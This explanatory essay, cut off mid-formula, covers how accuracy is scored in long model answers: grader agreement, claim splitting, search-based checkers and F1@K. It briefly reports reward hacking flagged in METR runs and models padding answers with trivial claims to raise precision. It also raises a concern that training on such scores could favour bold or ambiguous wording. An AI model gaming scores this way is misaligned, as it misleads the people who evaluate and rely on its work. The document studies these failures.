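# Why open-ended answers are hard to score for accuracy, clarity and the separation of opinion from fact

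## Open-ended answers and what it takes to score them

An open-ended prompt is a request that many different answers could satisfy, so there is no single correct text to compare an answer with. People send such prompts to language models (programs that write text in reply to text, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude) whenever they ask for an explanation, a summary or a description. Anyone who builds or buys a model wants to know how good its answers are, so a grader, either a person or another model, has to score them. The score should depend on whether the answer is accurate, whether a reader can follow it, and whether the reader can tell its opinions from its facts. Graders disagree about all three, often for good reasons.

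A computer can mark answers to "What is the capital of Portugal?" against a key with one entry. No such key exists for "Describe Lisbon", because two good descriptions might not share a single sentence. One might cover the river, the hills and the trams, and the other the earthquake and the rebuilding that followed.

### Where answer keys already fail

Computers usually mark short answers by exact match. The program ignores capitals, punctuation and articles, and counts an answer as correct only if the rest matches an entry on a list of accepted answers. If the list contains only "Lisbon", the program marks both "The capital is Lisbon" and "Lisboa" wrong.

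In *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023) compared exact-match scoring with human judgment. They drew 301 questions at random from a popular set of 3,610 factual test questions and collected answers from 12 question-answering systems, which gave 1,490 distinct question-answer pairs. Two people judged every pair. They could use a search engine, but they did not know which system had written an answer or whether it came from the answer key. By exact match, InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, got 12.6% of the questions right when its prompt contained no worked examples. By human judgment, it got 71.4% right. With 64 example questions and answers in its prompt, the same model ranked second to last by exact match and first by human judgment.

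Of the 493 pairs that the judges accepted and exact match rejected, about half contained a listed answer in different words. Another fifth came from questions with many right answers. For example, one question asked for a government monopoly in the United States, and the key omitted the Postal Service, which was a correct answer. In some pairs, the key was wrong.

Human judgement fixed most of this, but the two judges disagreed on 202 of the 1,490 pairs (13.6%), and a third judge settled those. The judges had helped write the paper, so carelessness is probably not the explanation. Kamalloo and colleagues trace most of the disagreements to questions that are more likely to have subjective answers, though their examples have little to do with taste. They include questions about the corporate tax rate in Great Britain, who dies in *The Lost City of Z*, and the latest series of a television show.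 The facts are settled in each case, but the question doesn't make clear which fact, or how many of them, the asker wants. On a second set of questions, from which reviewers had already removed the ambiguous and outdated ones, two judges still disagreed on 150 of 1,872 pairs (8.0%). Clearer questions seem to help, but some disagreement remains even when the answer is a few words long.

Longer answers were also harder to grade. Without examples to imitate, InstructGPT tended to write full statements with extra information, and the human judges rejected 86 of its answers. Kamalloo and colleagues found that 47 of those contained content they could not trace to any source. When they used InstructGPT as the grader, it accepted 30 of the 47, while GPT-4, then new, accepted 9. Both graders were given the correct short answer, but a prompt like "Describe Lisbon" has no correct short answer to give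 them.

### The Lisbon answer

Suppose a model replies to "Describe Lisbon" with the following seven sentences. Each poses a different difficulty.

1. *Lisbon is the capital of Portugal.* This is true and takes seconds to check, but it tells the reader very little, and a simple count of true sentences gives it full credit anyway.
2. *About three million people live there.* That is roughly the population of the metropolitan area; the municipality has far fewer people, so the verdict depends on what "there" means.
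3. *An earthquake destroyed most of the city in 1775.* The earthquake happened, but in 1755, so the sentence is mostly right and contains a plain error.
4. *It is one of the oldest cities in Western Europe.* "One of the oldest" sets no cut-off, and historians can date the start of a city in more than one way.
5. *It is safe to walk around at night.* Crime figures bear on this, but so do the street, the walker and how much risk the reader will accept.
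6. *Tourism has ruined the Alfama district.* Rents and resident numbers can show that the district changed, while "ruined" adds a judgement about the change.
7. *It is the most beautiful capital in Europe.* No evidence could settle this, and the sentence has the same grammar as sentence 1.

Sentences 6 and 7 are opinions about value or taste, stated as fact with no sign of whose opinions they are. A grader who cares only about accuracy has to decide whether to mark them false, mark them unsupported or leave them out of the count, and that choice can change the score a lot. If sentences 1, 2 and 4 pass and sentence 3 fails, the answer scores 3 out of 4 when the grader leaves out sentences 5 to 7, and 3 out of 7 when the grader counts them as unsupported.

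### Three demands on a scoring procedure

Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, asked for work on this kind of procedure, which takes a text and its context and returns a numerical score for factual accuracy. Hilton set three requirements for it.

- People can carry it out.
- Different people who follow it reach the same score, except perhaps for a few judgement calls that no rule can remove.
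- Selecting texts with high scores does good, compared with selecting them by some other procedure.

Any one of these demands is easy to meet alone. A rule that gives a point for every sentence found word for word in an encyclopaedia is quick to apply, and everyone who applies it gets the same number, but selecting for that number would produce copied encyclopaedia entries. A historian, a demographer and some residents of Alfama could spend a week on the seven sentences and might reach an excellent verdict, but nobody could pay for that across thousands of answers. Hilton's demand about good outcomes also covers what happens when people know the procedure, since readers may trust a text more if they understand and endorse the way graders scored it. Hilton expected any such score to become unreliable if people optimise for it hard enough, in line with Goodhart's law, the observation that a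 measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. A procedure can therefore meet this demand only up to some level of optimisation.

Hilton also warned that even on factual topics, many claims are vague, subjective or holistic, and very hard to evaluate without either expertise or a source that directly confirms or refutes them. Hilton suggested taking answers from WebGPT, an OpenAI system that browsed the web and cited what it found, and trying to judge them without the citations. The Lisbon answer contains all three kinds of claim. Sentence 4 is vague and sentence 7 is subjective. Sentence 6 is holistic because it sums up a whole district over many years, so no single record could confirm it.

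Accuracy is hard to judge, but Hilton argued in a companion post, *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI* (2022), that falsehoods are less ambiguous to judge than unhelpfulness or harm. That comparison seems right, though Hilton conceded that existing proposals for judging truthfulness were not yet precise enough to train a model on. The post also tentatively suggests that, in ordinary use, 99.9% of a model's unhedged claims (those without wording such as "probably" to mark uncertainty) should be free of negligent falsehood, meaning a statement that is unacceptably likely to be false when the model could have known this. To confirm a failure rate of one in a thousand, graders would have to make errors much more rarely than that, but the judges in the 2023 study disagreed about one short answer in seven.

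### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement makes graders look better than they are, because two people who tossed coins to decide between "correct" and "incorrect" would agree half the time. The standard correction is kappa, which measures agreement after subtracting what chance alone would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which the graders agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If they agree on 75% of cases and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is 0.25 / 0.5 = 0.5. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

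Kamalloo and colleagues report a kappa of 0.728 for their two judges. Raw agreement was 86.4%, so the agreement expected by chance must have been close to 50%. If both judges had marked nine answers in ten as correct, chance alone would have given 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% agreement, and the same raw agreement would have given a kappa of about 0.25. It is therefore risky to compare kappas between studies with different mixes of good and bad answers.

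Kappa also doesn't measure whether the graders are right. Two graders who both misremember the earthquake's date as 1775 agree perfectly on sentence 3.

### Ways to collect a judgement

The oldest approach to scoring longer texts compares them with a reference answer, which is an expert's example of a good response. A program measures how many words the model's answer shares with the reference. If the reference is "An earthquake destroyed most of the city in 1755," then sentence 3 of the Lisbon answer, which gives the wrong year, shares six of its seven words with it, not counting articles. That earns 0.86 on a common overlap score that runs from 0 to 1. A correct paraphrase, "The 1755 quake left little of Lisbon standing," shares only two of its seven words and scores 0.29. The false sentence scores higher because the program counts the wrong year as just one mismatched word.

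In pairwise comparison, a grader sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, without needing a reference answer. Most people find this easier than giving a mark out of ten, and it works for qualities that nobody has managed to define. But the result is only relative, so the better of two descriptions of Lisbon may still give the wrong year for the earthquake. The method also combines all the qualities of an answer into one choice. If one grader prefers a dull, correct answer and another prefers a vivid one with a single error, their votes show that they disagree but not why.

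A rubric is a written list of criteria, often weighted, that makes the reasons for a score explicit. A rubric for "Describe Lisbon" might give two points for correct dates and one point for saying which boundary a population figure refers to, and take a point off for each matter of taste worded as fact. Graders with a rubric have less to decide for themselves, but the rubric's author has to choose the weights, and another author could defend different ones. Two graders can also still disagree over whether "ruined" in sentence 6 is a matter of taste.

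### What the scores are for

The 2023 study shows how far a poor scoring method can distort a ranking of models. Scores are also used to train models, and a flaw in the scoring can then end up in a model's behaviour.

The usual link between graders and training is a reward model, which is a model trained to predict graders' judgements. A developer collects many pairwise comparisons from labellers (people paid to score or compare answers). The reward model gives each answer a number $r$, and training adjusts those numbers until they predict the labellers' choices. In the most common version, the predicted probability that a labeller prefers answer A to answer B is

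$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

so that equal scores predict an even split and a lead of one point predicts that A wins about 73% of the time. The developer then trains the language model to write answers with a high $r$. Suppose labellers in a hurry tend to prefer "It is the most beautiful capital in Europe" to "Many visitors find it beautiful". The reward model will then give the bolder wording a higher number, and the language model will write more of it, about Lisbon and probably about much else.

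Hilton pointed out that disagreement between labellers makes training worse and makes the labellers harder to supervise. If two careful people differ on one answer in seven, a manager who sees a labeller disagree with a colleague can't easily tell whether that labeller was careless or just read the question differently.

Training with automatic checks avoids much of this, and current models do better on tasks that can be checked this way. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tests them mostly on software tasks for which a program can check success. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, people still review runs flagged as possible reward hacks, in which a model may have earned the score without doing the job. METR also found that performance drops substantially when graders judge the work as a whole instead of relying on the automatic check.

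METR's update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) added longer and more open-ended tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of coverage by MIT Technology Review, attributes the rapid gains in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on problems with checkable solutions. That method is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm.

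In one of METR's judgement tasks, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. The newest models have still improved at it, from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar". In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI's models do less well on real tasks set by its employees than on METR's original, more checkable ones, and that people disagree about how to interpret the gap. Some of that disagreement is probably unavoidable, because a low mark on a task without an answer key may reflect poor work or unreliable marking, and nobody can tell which from the mark alone. Matt Putz, a co-author of the update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

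## Dividing an answer into claims that can be checked

Most methods for scoring the accuracy of a long answer start by splitting it into claims, which are single statements that a grader can check separately. The grader looks for evidence on each claim, and the score is usually precision, the share of checked claims that the evidence supports. A single verdict on the whole answer would be too crude, since even one sentence can mix supported and unsupported information. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) found in *FActScore* that ChatGPT's sentences contained an average of 4.4 pieces of information, and that 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported pieces.

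The way an answer is divided into claims determines the number of claims and how many of them one error can make false, so it can change the score substantially even before anyone checks the claims.

### From sentences to claims

A program first splits the text at the ends of sentences. This is easy for the Lisbon answer, but many model answers contain bulleted lists, and a bullet may mean little without the line above it. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) gives the example of a bullet about investing in renewable energy, which could be advice or a report of what a company has done, depending on its heading.

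Each sentence then has to make sense alone, and five of the seven Lisbon sentences don't. Sentence 2 has "there", sentence 3 has "the city", and sentences 4 and 7 have "It". Sentence 5 also begins with "It", but the word refers to nothing (as in "it is raining"), so the splitter has to add the missing place: "It is safe to walk around Lisbon at night." The splitter's choice of words can determine the verdict, since sentence 2 is true or false depending on which boundary replaces "there".

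Some methods next drop sentences that nobody could verify, which here are 5, 6 and 7. Finally, the splitter breaks up sentences that make more than one statement, so sentence 3 becomes "An earthquake destroyed most of Lisbon" and "This happened in 1775". Some methods do these steps in a different order or all at once.

A language model usually does the rewriting, following instructions and a few worked examples, and it can introduce errors or remove them. For example, it might correct the earthquake's date to 1755 while copying sentence 3, and the check would then miss the mistake. To prevent this, *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) uses a prompt that requires the model to copy every claim exactly as written, even if it looks wrong. That requirement is hard to reconcile with replacing "there". The same prompt limits the list to ten claims, or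 to four per sentence if that is fewer, so an answer of thirty sentences gets no more claims than the Lisbon answer. Min and colleagues found that facts later in an answer are less accurate, so a list filled from the beginning of a long answer would probably make the answer look more accurate than it is.

### FActScore and its biographies

FActScore made this approach popular. It splits an answer into "atomic facts", which Min and colleagues define as short sentences that each convey one piece of information. They asked three systems for biographies of 183 people who have Wikipedia pages. InstructGPT drafted the list of atomic facts for each biography, and people revised it. Other people then marked each fact as supported by Wikipedia, not supported, or irrelevant to the request. The systems declined some requests. In the biographies they wrote, Wikipedia supported 42.5% of InstructGPT's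 facts, 58.3% of ChatGPT's and 71.5% of those from PerplexityAI, which could search the web. These percentages include irrelevant facts in the total but don't count them as supported.

The score rests on three assumptions:

- Nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a given fact.
- Every fact matters equally.
- The source does not contradict itself.

Min and colleagues chose biographies because they are specific and mostly free of opinion, so they fit these assumptions fairly well. But of the 30 unsupported facts they examined from PerplexityAI, five were subjective. One came from a journalist's tribute to the actor Chadwick Boseman, which PerplexityAI had copied from Wikipedia as if it were fact.

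The method has no category for statements that nobody could check, so the Lisbon answer gets 3 of 7, or 43%, with sentences 2 and 4 again counted as true. The three sentences about safety, Alfama and beauty lower the score as much as three invented dates would. Min and colleagues say that FActScore does not apply to facts that are nuanced, open-ended or debatable, and a description of a city contains many of these.

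### VeriScore and verifiable claims

*VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) presents a method for scoring answers that mix facts with other material. The paper mainly criticizes SAFE, an earlier method that adapted FActScore's splitting prompt for other subjects. From an explanation of plant pigments, SAFE extracted the statement that betacyanin is like a superhero cape. SAFE treated this figure of speech as a fact to check, so a failure to find evidence for it would count against the answer. SAFE also extracted the true but useless statement "3.2 is a number".

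VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, each describing one event or state with the details, such as time and place, needed to identify it. It skips advice, fiction and opinion. To help resolve pronouns, VeriScore gives the model up to three sentences before the current one and one after it. FActScore had no such step and could produce claims like "His notable film credits include The Game", which don't identify the person.

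VeriScore extracts more claims from some kinds of text than from others, as it should. It extracted 2.31 claims per sentence from GPT-4's continuations of recent non-fiction books and 0.03 from GPT-4's short stories.

Three people compared VeriScore's lists with SAFE's on 120 texts and preferred VeriScore's in 93% of the 360 judgements. The instructions asked for the list with the most verifiable and the least unverifiable content, which is what VeriScore was designed to produce. The result is therefore good evidence that VeriScore meets that aim, but weaker evidence that its lists are better in general. To save time and money, Song and colleagues left out SAFE's last step, which discards claims it classifies as not worth checking. They report that this step discards good claims too, so including it might not have helped SAFE much.

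VeriScore's approach would skip the last three Lisbon sentences, which raises the score to 75%.

### Claimify and ambiguous sentences

A splitter that skips too much can leave out errors along with opinions. Metropolitansky and Larson, both at Microsoft Research, built a splitter called Claimify and a set of tests for comparing it with others. They judge a list of claims on whether the claims follow from the source text, whether they capture everything verifiable and leave out the rest (coverage), and whether each claim keeps its meaning out of context.

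Claimify works on one sentence at a time, with the surrounding sentences and the question as context. A model first checks whether the sentence contains anything verifiable and, if only part of it is verifiable, rewrites the sentence to keep that part. For example, it removes "mind blowing" from a sentence about a neutron star spinning at "mind blowing speeds" of up to 600 rotations per second, but keeps the number. Claimify then checks for ambiguity. One sentence in the test data mentions "the announcement of the winning project by Ryo Taniguchi", and Taniguchi may have made either the announcement or the project. Claimify chooses a meaning only if a group of readers would probably agree on it from the context. Otherwise it discards the whole sentence, including any parts that are clear. It then turns the remaining sentences into claims.

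The test data were 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot, containing 6,490 sentences. Three annotators marked which sentences contained a factual claim. In the first practice round, their agreement was only 0.44 by Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure similar to kappa. It reached 0.72 in the main round, after two rounds of practice and discussion. Metropolitansky and Larson then ran Claimify, VeriScore, SAFE and DnD (the splitter from *DnDScore*, 2024) on these answers, using the same underlying model for all four.

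| Splitter | Claims tested | Claims that follow from the text | Factual sentences it took claims from | Other sentences it rightly skipped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VeriScore | 7,420 | 99.2% | 67.8% | 97.9% |
| Claimify | 12,406 | 99.0% | 93.9% | 88.3% |
| SAFE | 22,786 | 96.6% | 99.5% | 6.5% |
| DnD | 27,717 | 89.1% | 99.6% | 2.7% |

VeriScore extracted no claims from almost a third of the sentences that contained a factual claim, so an error in one of those sentences could never lower the score. SAFE and DnD, which have no instructions for skipping sentences, extracted claims from nearly every one. Claimify has the best balance on this set. The comparison probably favours it somewhat, since one of its authors was among the three annotators and settled their disagreements, but that can't explain gaps this large.

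The results on context are closer. Metropolitansky and Larson say that missing context matters if it would change what the fact-check finds. Their example is a podcast episode about electric cars in which a John Smith supports government regulation. The bare claim "John Smith supports government regulations" could fail because Smith opposes regulation in health care. To test this, they wrote a fuller version of each claim, searched for evidence on both versions, and compared the outcomes. Using Google, 80.6% of Claimify's claims passed, against about 78% for each of the other three splitters. So with every splitter, roughly one claim in five had lost context that changed the verdict or left it based on the wrong evidence.

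Claimify's practice of dropping ambiguous sentences also has drawbacks. If it classified sentence 2 as ambiguous because readers would not agree on which Lisbon it means, the score would be 2 of 3, or 67%. More seriously, because the score ignores ambiguous sentences, training a model on it could lead the model to write more of them. This is an obvious concern, though nobody seems to have tested it.

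### How claim size changes the score

Suppose everyone agrees to score only sentences 1 to 4. The score still depends on how finely the splitter cuts them. If sentence $i$ yields $n_i$ claims and the evidence supports $s_i$ of them, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\sum_i s_i}{\sum_i n_i}$$

so a sentence counts in proportion to the number of claims the splitter takes from it. Cutting a true sentence into more true pieces raises the score. Cutting up a false sentence usually raises it too, because most of the pieces may be true. The text of the Lisbon answer is the same in every row below.

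| Treatment of the Lisbon answer | Supported claims | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All seven sentences as claims | 3 of 7 | 43% |
| Only sentences 1 to 4 | 3 of 4 | 75% |
| Sentence 3 split into the destruction and the date | 4 of 5 | 80% |
| Sentence 1 also split into "Lisbon is a city", "Lisbon is in Portugal" and "Lisbon is a capital" | 6 of 7 | 86% |
| Sentence 1 whole, but sentence 3 split into three overlapping claims that all include 1775 | 3 of 6 | 50% |

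Real splitters do what the last row shows. Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) noticed in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* that FActScore's prompt often produces claims that repeat earlier ones with a detail added, so one mistake can make several claims false.

They also measured the effect on real data. They split the biographies that 12 language models had written for the FActScore study in several ways and scored each set of claims with the same checker. Depending on the method, the average biography yielded between 20.2 and 43.5 claims, and the average score ran from 24.1% to 35.3%. Most of the range in scores comes from one method, which cut sentences up by their grammar and produced odd claims such as "Rights are civil". Without it, the average scores lie between 33.0% and 35.3%.

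Averages over 12 models hide larger changes in individual scores. GPT-4's score varied from 51.1% to 56.1% even with the grammar-based method excluded. Alpaca 65B, an open model, scored 3.3 points above InstructGPT with FActScore's own splitter but 0.4 points below it with a coarser one. A three-point lead on a score like this is therefore weak evidence that one model is more accurate, unless the lead holds up under a different splitter.

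A model can also exploit the count. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, point out that a biography repeating "Biden is a human" ten times would get a perfect score, and they showed that models trained to write obvious or repetitive text could score above 80%. Their remedy is to filter the list before the check. It gives each claim $c$ a weight

$$w(c) = -\log P(c \mid H)$$

where $H$ is a set of statements true of almost any subject of that kind, such as "this person exists". A claim that is nearly certain given $H$ gets a weight near zero. The filter then selects the set of claims with the greatest total weight in which no claim implies another. In their tests, padding a biography raised the ordinary score above that of the clean version, but the filtered score did not reward it.

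*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) addresses the opposite problem. VeriScore keeps the time and place inside a claim, so one wrong year makes the entire claim fail. TriQua stores the core statement and its qualifiers together to keep the context for the search, but scores them separately and counts repeated parts once. Sentence 3 then gets one point out of two. The Lisbon answer scores 80%, or 83% if TriQua also treats "in Western Europe" in sentence 4 as a qualifier.

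Liu and colleagues compared TriQua's and VeriScore's scores with human scores on 157 biographies written by ChatGPT. TriQua's were closer with all five models they tried, with an average error of about 8 percentage points against about 9 for VeriScore. However, the human scores were based on FActScore's atomic facts, so the result shows that TriQua's way of counting resembles FActScore's and is weaker evidence that either counts correctly.

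### Whether a natural unit exists

These problems would matter less if every text had one correct set of claims. Wanner and colleagues turned to philosophy for a way to find such a set. Bertrand Russell held that the simplest facts give a property of one individual or a relation between individuals. If events also count as individuals, the month, day and place of a death are separate facts. Wanner and colleagues applied this approach by hand to one sentence about Alfred Hitchcock's death and films and got 15 claims, with separate claims for the month and the day. A model prompted with examples of the approach got eight claims and kept the date whole.

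Metropolitansky and Larson doubt that there is a clear point at which to stop dividing a sentence into claims. "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" makes two claims, one for each state, but it also implies that at least one state has such a ban and that California exists. Wanner and colleagues avoid the claim that California exists by not counting existence as a property, which is a reasonable rule but one they chose. Sentence 3 of the Lisbon answer also implies a true claim, that an earthquake hit Lisbon in the eighteenth century, and a splitter that listed it would raise the score again.

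In practice, people and models also disagree about what counts as a single claim. In *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), human annotators and ChatGPT split the same 277 sentences into claims and produced different numbers of claims for 66 of them. Song and colleagues concede that their definition of a verifiable claim is only a working one.

The best size may instead depend on the checker. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) reports that checking models do best with claims of a particular size, and that FActScore's splitter doesn't produce claims of that size. *MiniCheck* (2024) reports that splitting claims before checking them made almost no difference to accuracy with GPT-4 as the checker and gave mixed results with smaller specialised checkers, while the cost rose two to four times. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) offers a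 likely reason. Splitting helped when each small claim came with its own matching evidence, but when every piece got the same evidence as the original claim, it didn't help and sometimes made results worse.

I take this to mean that the unit is a convention, like the boundary chosen for counting a city's population. It can still be useful if everyone being compared is measured by it, but "75% accurate" means little unless we know which splitter was used.

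### What separation loses

Some statements assert a connection between facts, and splitting them into separate claims removes it. Song and colleagues discuss the claim that a 1968 karate championship "solidified" Chuck Norris's reputation as one of the world's best martial artists. A grader could confirm both the victory and the reputation without learning whether the victory strengthened the reputation. If the splitter keeps the sentence whole, the claim is long and hard to find evidence for, so it will often fail the check even if it is true.

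Dividing a sentence into claims can also drop small words that affect its meaning. *DnDScore* gives the example of a sentence saying that an actor "first gained recognition in the mid-1990s" for a role in *Schindler's List*. None of the six claims drawn from it contains "first". If the actor had been famous since the 1980s, the sentence would be wrong, but all six claims could still pass.

A claim taken out of an answer may also fail to identify the person it is about. In *Molecular Facts*, Gunjal and Durrett (2024) give the example of a claim that Ann Jansson, a Swedish footballer, won a medal at the 1986 European Athletics Championships. If the claim gives only her name, a checker may accept evidence about another Ann Jansson. Adding "the Swedish footballer" fixes that. Adding her date of birth and club as well would make the claim harder to confirm, because few documents about her mention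 all of these details. Gunjal and Durrett therefore recommend adding only enough to identify the subject. In a test with artificial evidence, they estimated that two existing methods added too much context to an average of 6% of claims, so that a correct claim could fail because the evidence lacked a minor detail.

Errors are also hard to score when later sentences build on them. Suppose the Lisbon answer continued, "Rebuilding began the following year." If a splitter fills in the date from sentence 3, it writes "Rebuilding began in 1776", and one mistake counts twice. If it writes "Rebuilding began the year after the earthquake", a checker will compare the claim with the real earthquake of 1755 and may well accept it. FActScore's annotators could mark a fact as irrelevant when it depended on an earlier false one, but the fact still counted against the score, so the mistake counted twice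 there too.

*LOOMSUM* (2026), which concerns summaries of text and tables, instead allows one claim to span several sentences in its splitting instructions when wording such as "this increase" or "as a result" ties them together. The checker can then see how the sentences depend on each other, but a claim built from several sentences can be wrong in more ways, and it still earns only one point under simple counting.

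## Checking the claims and computing an accuracy score

Most automatic checkers turn each claim into a search query, then give the claim and the search results to a language model, which selects a verdict.

Sentence 3 of the Lisbon answer, rewritten to stand alone, is "An earthquake destroyed most of Lisbon in 1775." In *VeriFact* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a program sends several queries about a claim like this to Google and keeps snippets of text from the pages it finds. A model then labels the claim supported, contradicted or undecided. Nearly every page about the earthquake gives the year as 1755, so the label here should be "contradicted".

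Many methods label claims only as supported or unsupported, so a claim with no evidence gets the same label as a claim with evidence against it. If the Lisbon answer had named the year a small bakery in Alfama opened, a search might find nothing, and the year would count as an error even if it were correct. A third label separates these cases, but it doesn't necessarily change the score. VeriFact divides by all extracted claims, so an undecided claim lowers precision as much as a contradicted one.

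The verdict also depends on the wording of the search query. *VeriFastScore* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) compared the pages Google returned for extracted claims with those it returned for the original sentences. Only 17% of the pages from the claim searches also appeared in the sentence searches. The paper also notes that one search can return both supporting and contradicting passages for the same claim, which can flip the label.

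### Verdicts that depend on the reading

The verdict on sentence 2 ("About three million people live there") can easily flip in this way, because a search returns both the metropolitan figure and the municipal one, which is roughly half a million. If the checker uses the metropolitan figure, three of the four verifiable claims pass and precision is 75%. If it uses the municipal figure, two pass and precision is 50%. The choice of boundary can therefore lower precision as much as the wrong earthquake date does.

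*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021), a long proposal for standards of truthfulness in AI systems, suggests scoring each interpretation of an ambiguous statement separately, then averaging the scores, weighted by how likely a listener is to adopt each interpretation. Its example is "Mount Everest is the biggest mountain in the world", which is true of height and false of volume. If 60% of readers take "there" to mean the municipality, sentence 2 earns 0.4 of a point and the precision of the Lisbon answer is (1 + 0.4 + 0 + 1) / 4 = 60%. This is fairer than an all-or-nothing verdict, but someone has to find out how readers interpret each ambiguous claim, which could easily take more work than checking the claim.

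Sentence 4 ("one of the oldest cities in Western Europe") is harder to score because the grader can't simply choose between two figures. The sentence gives no cut-off for "one of the oldest", founding dates are uncertain, and the grader also has to decide which cities count. Athens would be an obvious rival, but Greece's place in Western Europe depends on whether the region is defined geographically or politically. A search would probably return many travel pages that repeat the sentence, so an automatic checker would tend to mark it "supported", while a careful historian might prefer "undecided".

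If undecided claims count against the answer, the historian's verdict lowers precision to 50%, even with the generous reading of sentence 2. If sentence 2 is also read strictly, only sentence 1 counts as correct and precision falls to 25%. Graders who agree on every fact about Lisbon could therefore report 75%, 50% or 25% for the same four claims.

### Claims that lose a condition

A checker can also reach the right verdict on a claim that misrepresents the original answer. Liu and colleagues collected answers from two models to 14 prompts written by real users, then had four annotators examine the 451 claims that SAFE's splitter extracted from those answers. The annotators judged 12.7% of the claims incomplete, and about half of those had lost a condition. One claim, for example, included a possible drop of 20–50% or more in the price of gold but omitted the condition that demand for gold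 jewellery disappeared. On average, SAFE extracted 24.5 claims per answer and missed 1.24 relations of time or cause.

VeriFact adds a repair step after SAFE's method of splitting an answer into claims. Three models look for incomplete claims and missing relations, and VeriFact then prompts a model to rewrite the claims and add the relations that any of the three flagged. Single models agreed poorly with the human annotators (an average kappa of 0.33), but the three together caught 89% of the incomplete claims and 85% of the missing relations. False alarms do little harm, since a claim that was already complete usually stays correct after a rewrite.

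On a test set of answers with many such problems, 22.5% of VeriFact's claims were incomplete, compared with 41.7% for the best of the four other methods. GPT-4o judged completeness in this test and was also one of the three flagging models, which could favour VeriFact. With only the other two flagging models, 26.3% of VeriFact's claims were incomplete, so the bias can't explain much of the gap.

When people completed the claims by hand and Liu and colleagues checked them again, 24.9% of the revised claims got a different label. The number of supported claims fell sharply and the number of contradicted claims rose. The 24.9% share would be different for ordinary answers, because the test set over-represents incomplete claims. But claims that have lost a condition tend to be labelled as supported, so a score that includes them is probably too high.

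### SAFE, LongFact and the price of a verdict

Jerry Wei and colleagues introduced SAFE in 2024 together with LongFact, a set of 2,280 prompts for long factual answers. SAFE first extracts and filters the claims in an answer. For each remaining claim, it writes a query and searches Google, five times by default, and then a model gives the verdict.

In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared SAFE with FActScore and their own method, BAFE. Three people with full internet access checked 786 claims from biographies, and their majority verdict counted as correct.

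| Method | Agreement with people | Cost per answer | Minutes per answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FActScore | 70.0% | $0.02 | 0.7 |
| SAFE | 84.5% | $0.49 | 28.7 |
| BAFE | 89.3% | $0.07 | 7.2 |

FActScore does worst mainly because it checks claims against a single Wikipedia page. In a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty, it rejected the true claim that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate* because Flaherty's page doesn't mention it. BAFE also starts with one Wikipedia page, but then runs one Google search for each claim the page doesn't support. SAFE's extra searches don't seem to improve accuracy. Zhao and colleagues saw many duplicate results among them and suspect that the surplus text distracts the model.

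At SAFE's rates, one model's answers to all 2,280 LongFact prompts would cost about $1,100 to check and, without parallel processing, take 45 days.

The agreement column is hard to interpret because the table doesn't show how many of the 786 claims were true. Zhao and colleagues used BAFE to score biographies by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and found that evidence supported 90% to 95% of the claims. If a similar share of the 786 claims were supported, a checker that marked every claim as supported would agree with people about as often as BAFE does.

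### Faster checking

VeriScore is quicker than SAFE but still slow. For an average answer of 14 sentences and 23 claims, it makes 14 model calls to extract the claims, 23 searches, and 23 more model calls to check them, which takes about 100 seconds in total.

Rajendhran and colleagues trained a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, to extract and check claims in one pass. Their method, VeriFastScore, uses the answer's original sentences as search queries, then gives the model the answer and all the search results together. The model returns a list of labelled claims. They report that VeriFastScore is 6.6 times as fast as VeriScore, but their average times, about 23 seconds for VeriFastScore and 104 for VeriScore, imply a ratio nearer 4.5, perhaps because they averaged the speed-up over individual answers.

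VeriFastScore was trained on VeriScore's output, so the main test is how closely it reproduces VeriScore. Across a dozen language models, the two methods' scores had a correlation of 0.94 for each model's average and 0.80 for individual answers. VeriFastScore found the same claim and gave it the same label 66% of the time, gave it a different label 18% of the time, and missed it 15% of the time. It therefore looks good enough to rank models, but much less safe for identifying which sentence in a description of Lisbon is wrong. It also inherits VeriScore's mistakes, which a high correlation with VeriScore can't reveal.

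### From precision to F1@K

Precision favors short answers. "Lisbon is the capital of Portugal" has perfect precision, while the full Lisbon answer scores lower because it attempts more. When Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o write biographies of about 100 words, BAFE found support for 94.5% of the claims, but at 500 words this fell to 90.5%. GPT-4o seems to start with the facts it is most reliable on and then run out of them. Early errors did not cause the drop, since later sentences were just as accurate after the experimenters put an error into the first sentence.

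SAFE's remedy is a score called F1@K, which combines precision with a simple form of recall. Recall needs some idea of how much a good answer should contain, and here that is just a number, K, of supported facts. Let $C$ be the number of checked claims and $S$ the number that the evidence supports. Then

$$P = \frac{S}{C}, \qquad R_K = \min\left(\frac{S}{K}, 1\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2 P R_K}{P + R_K}$$

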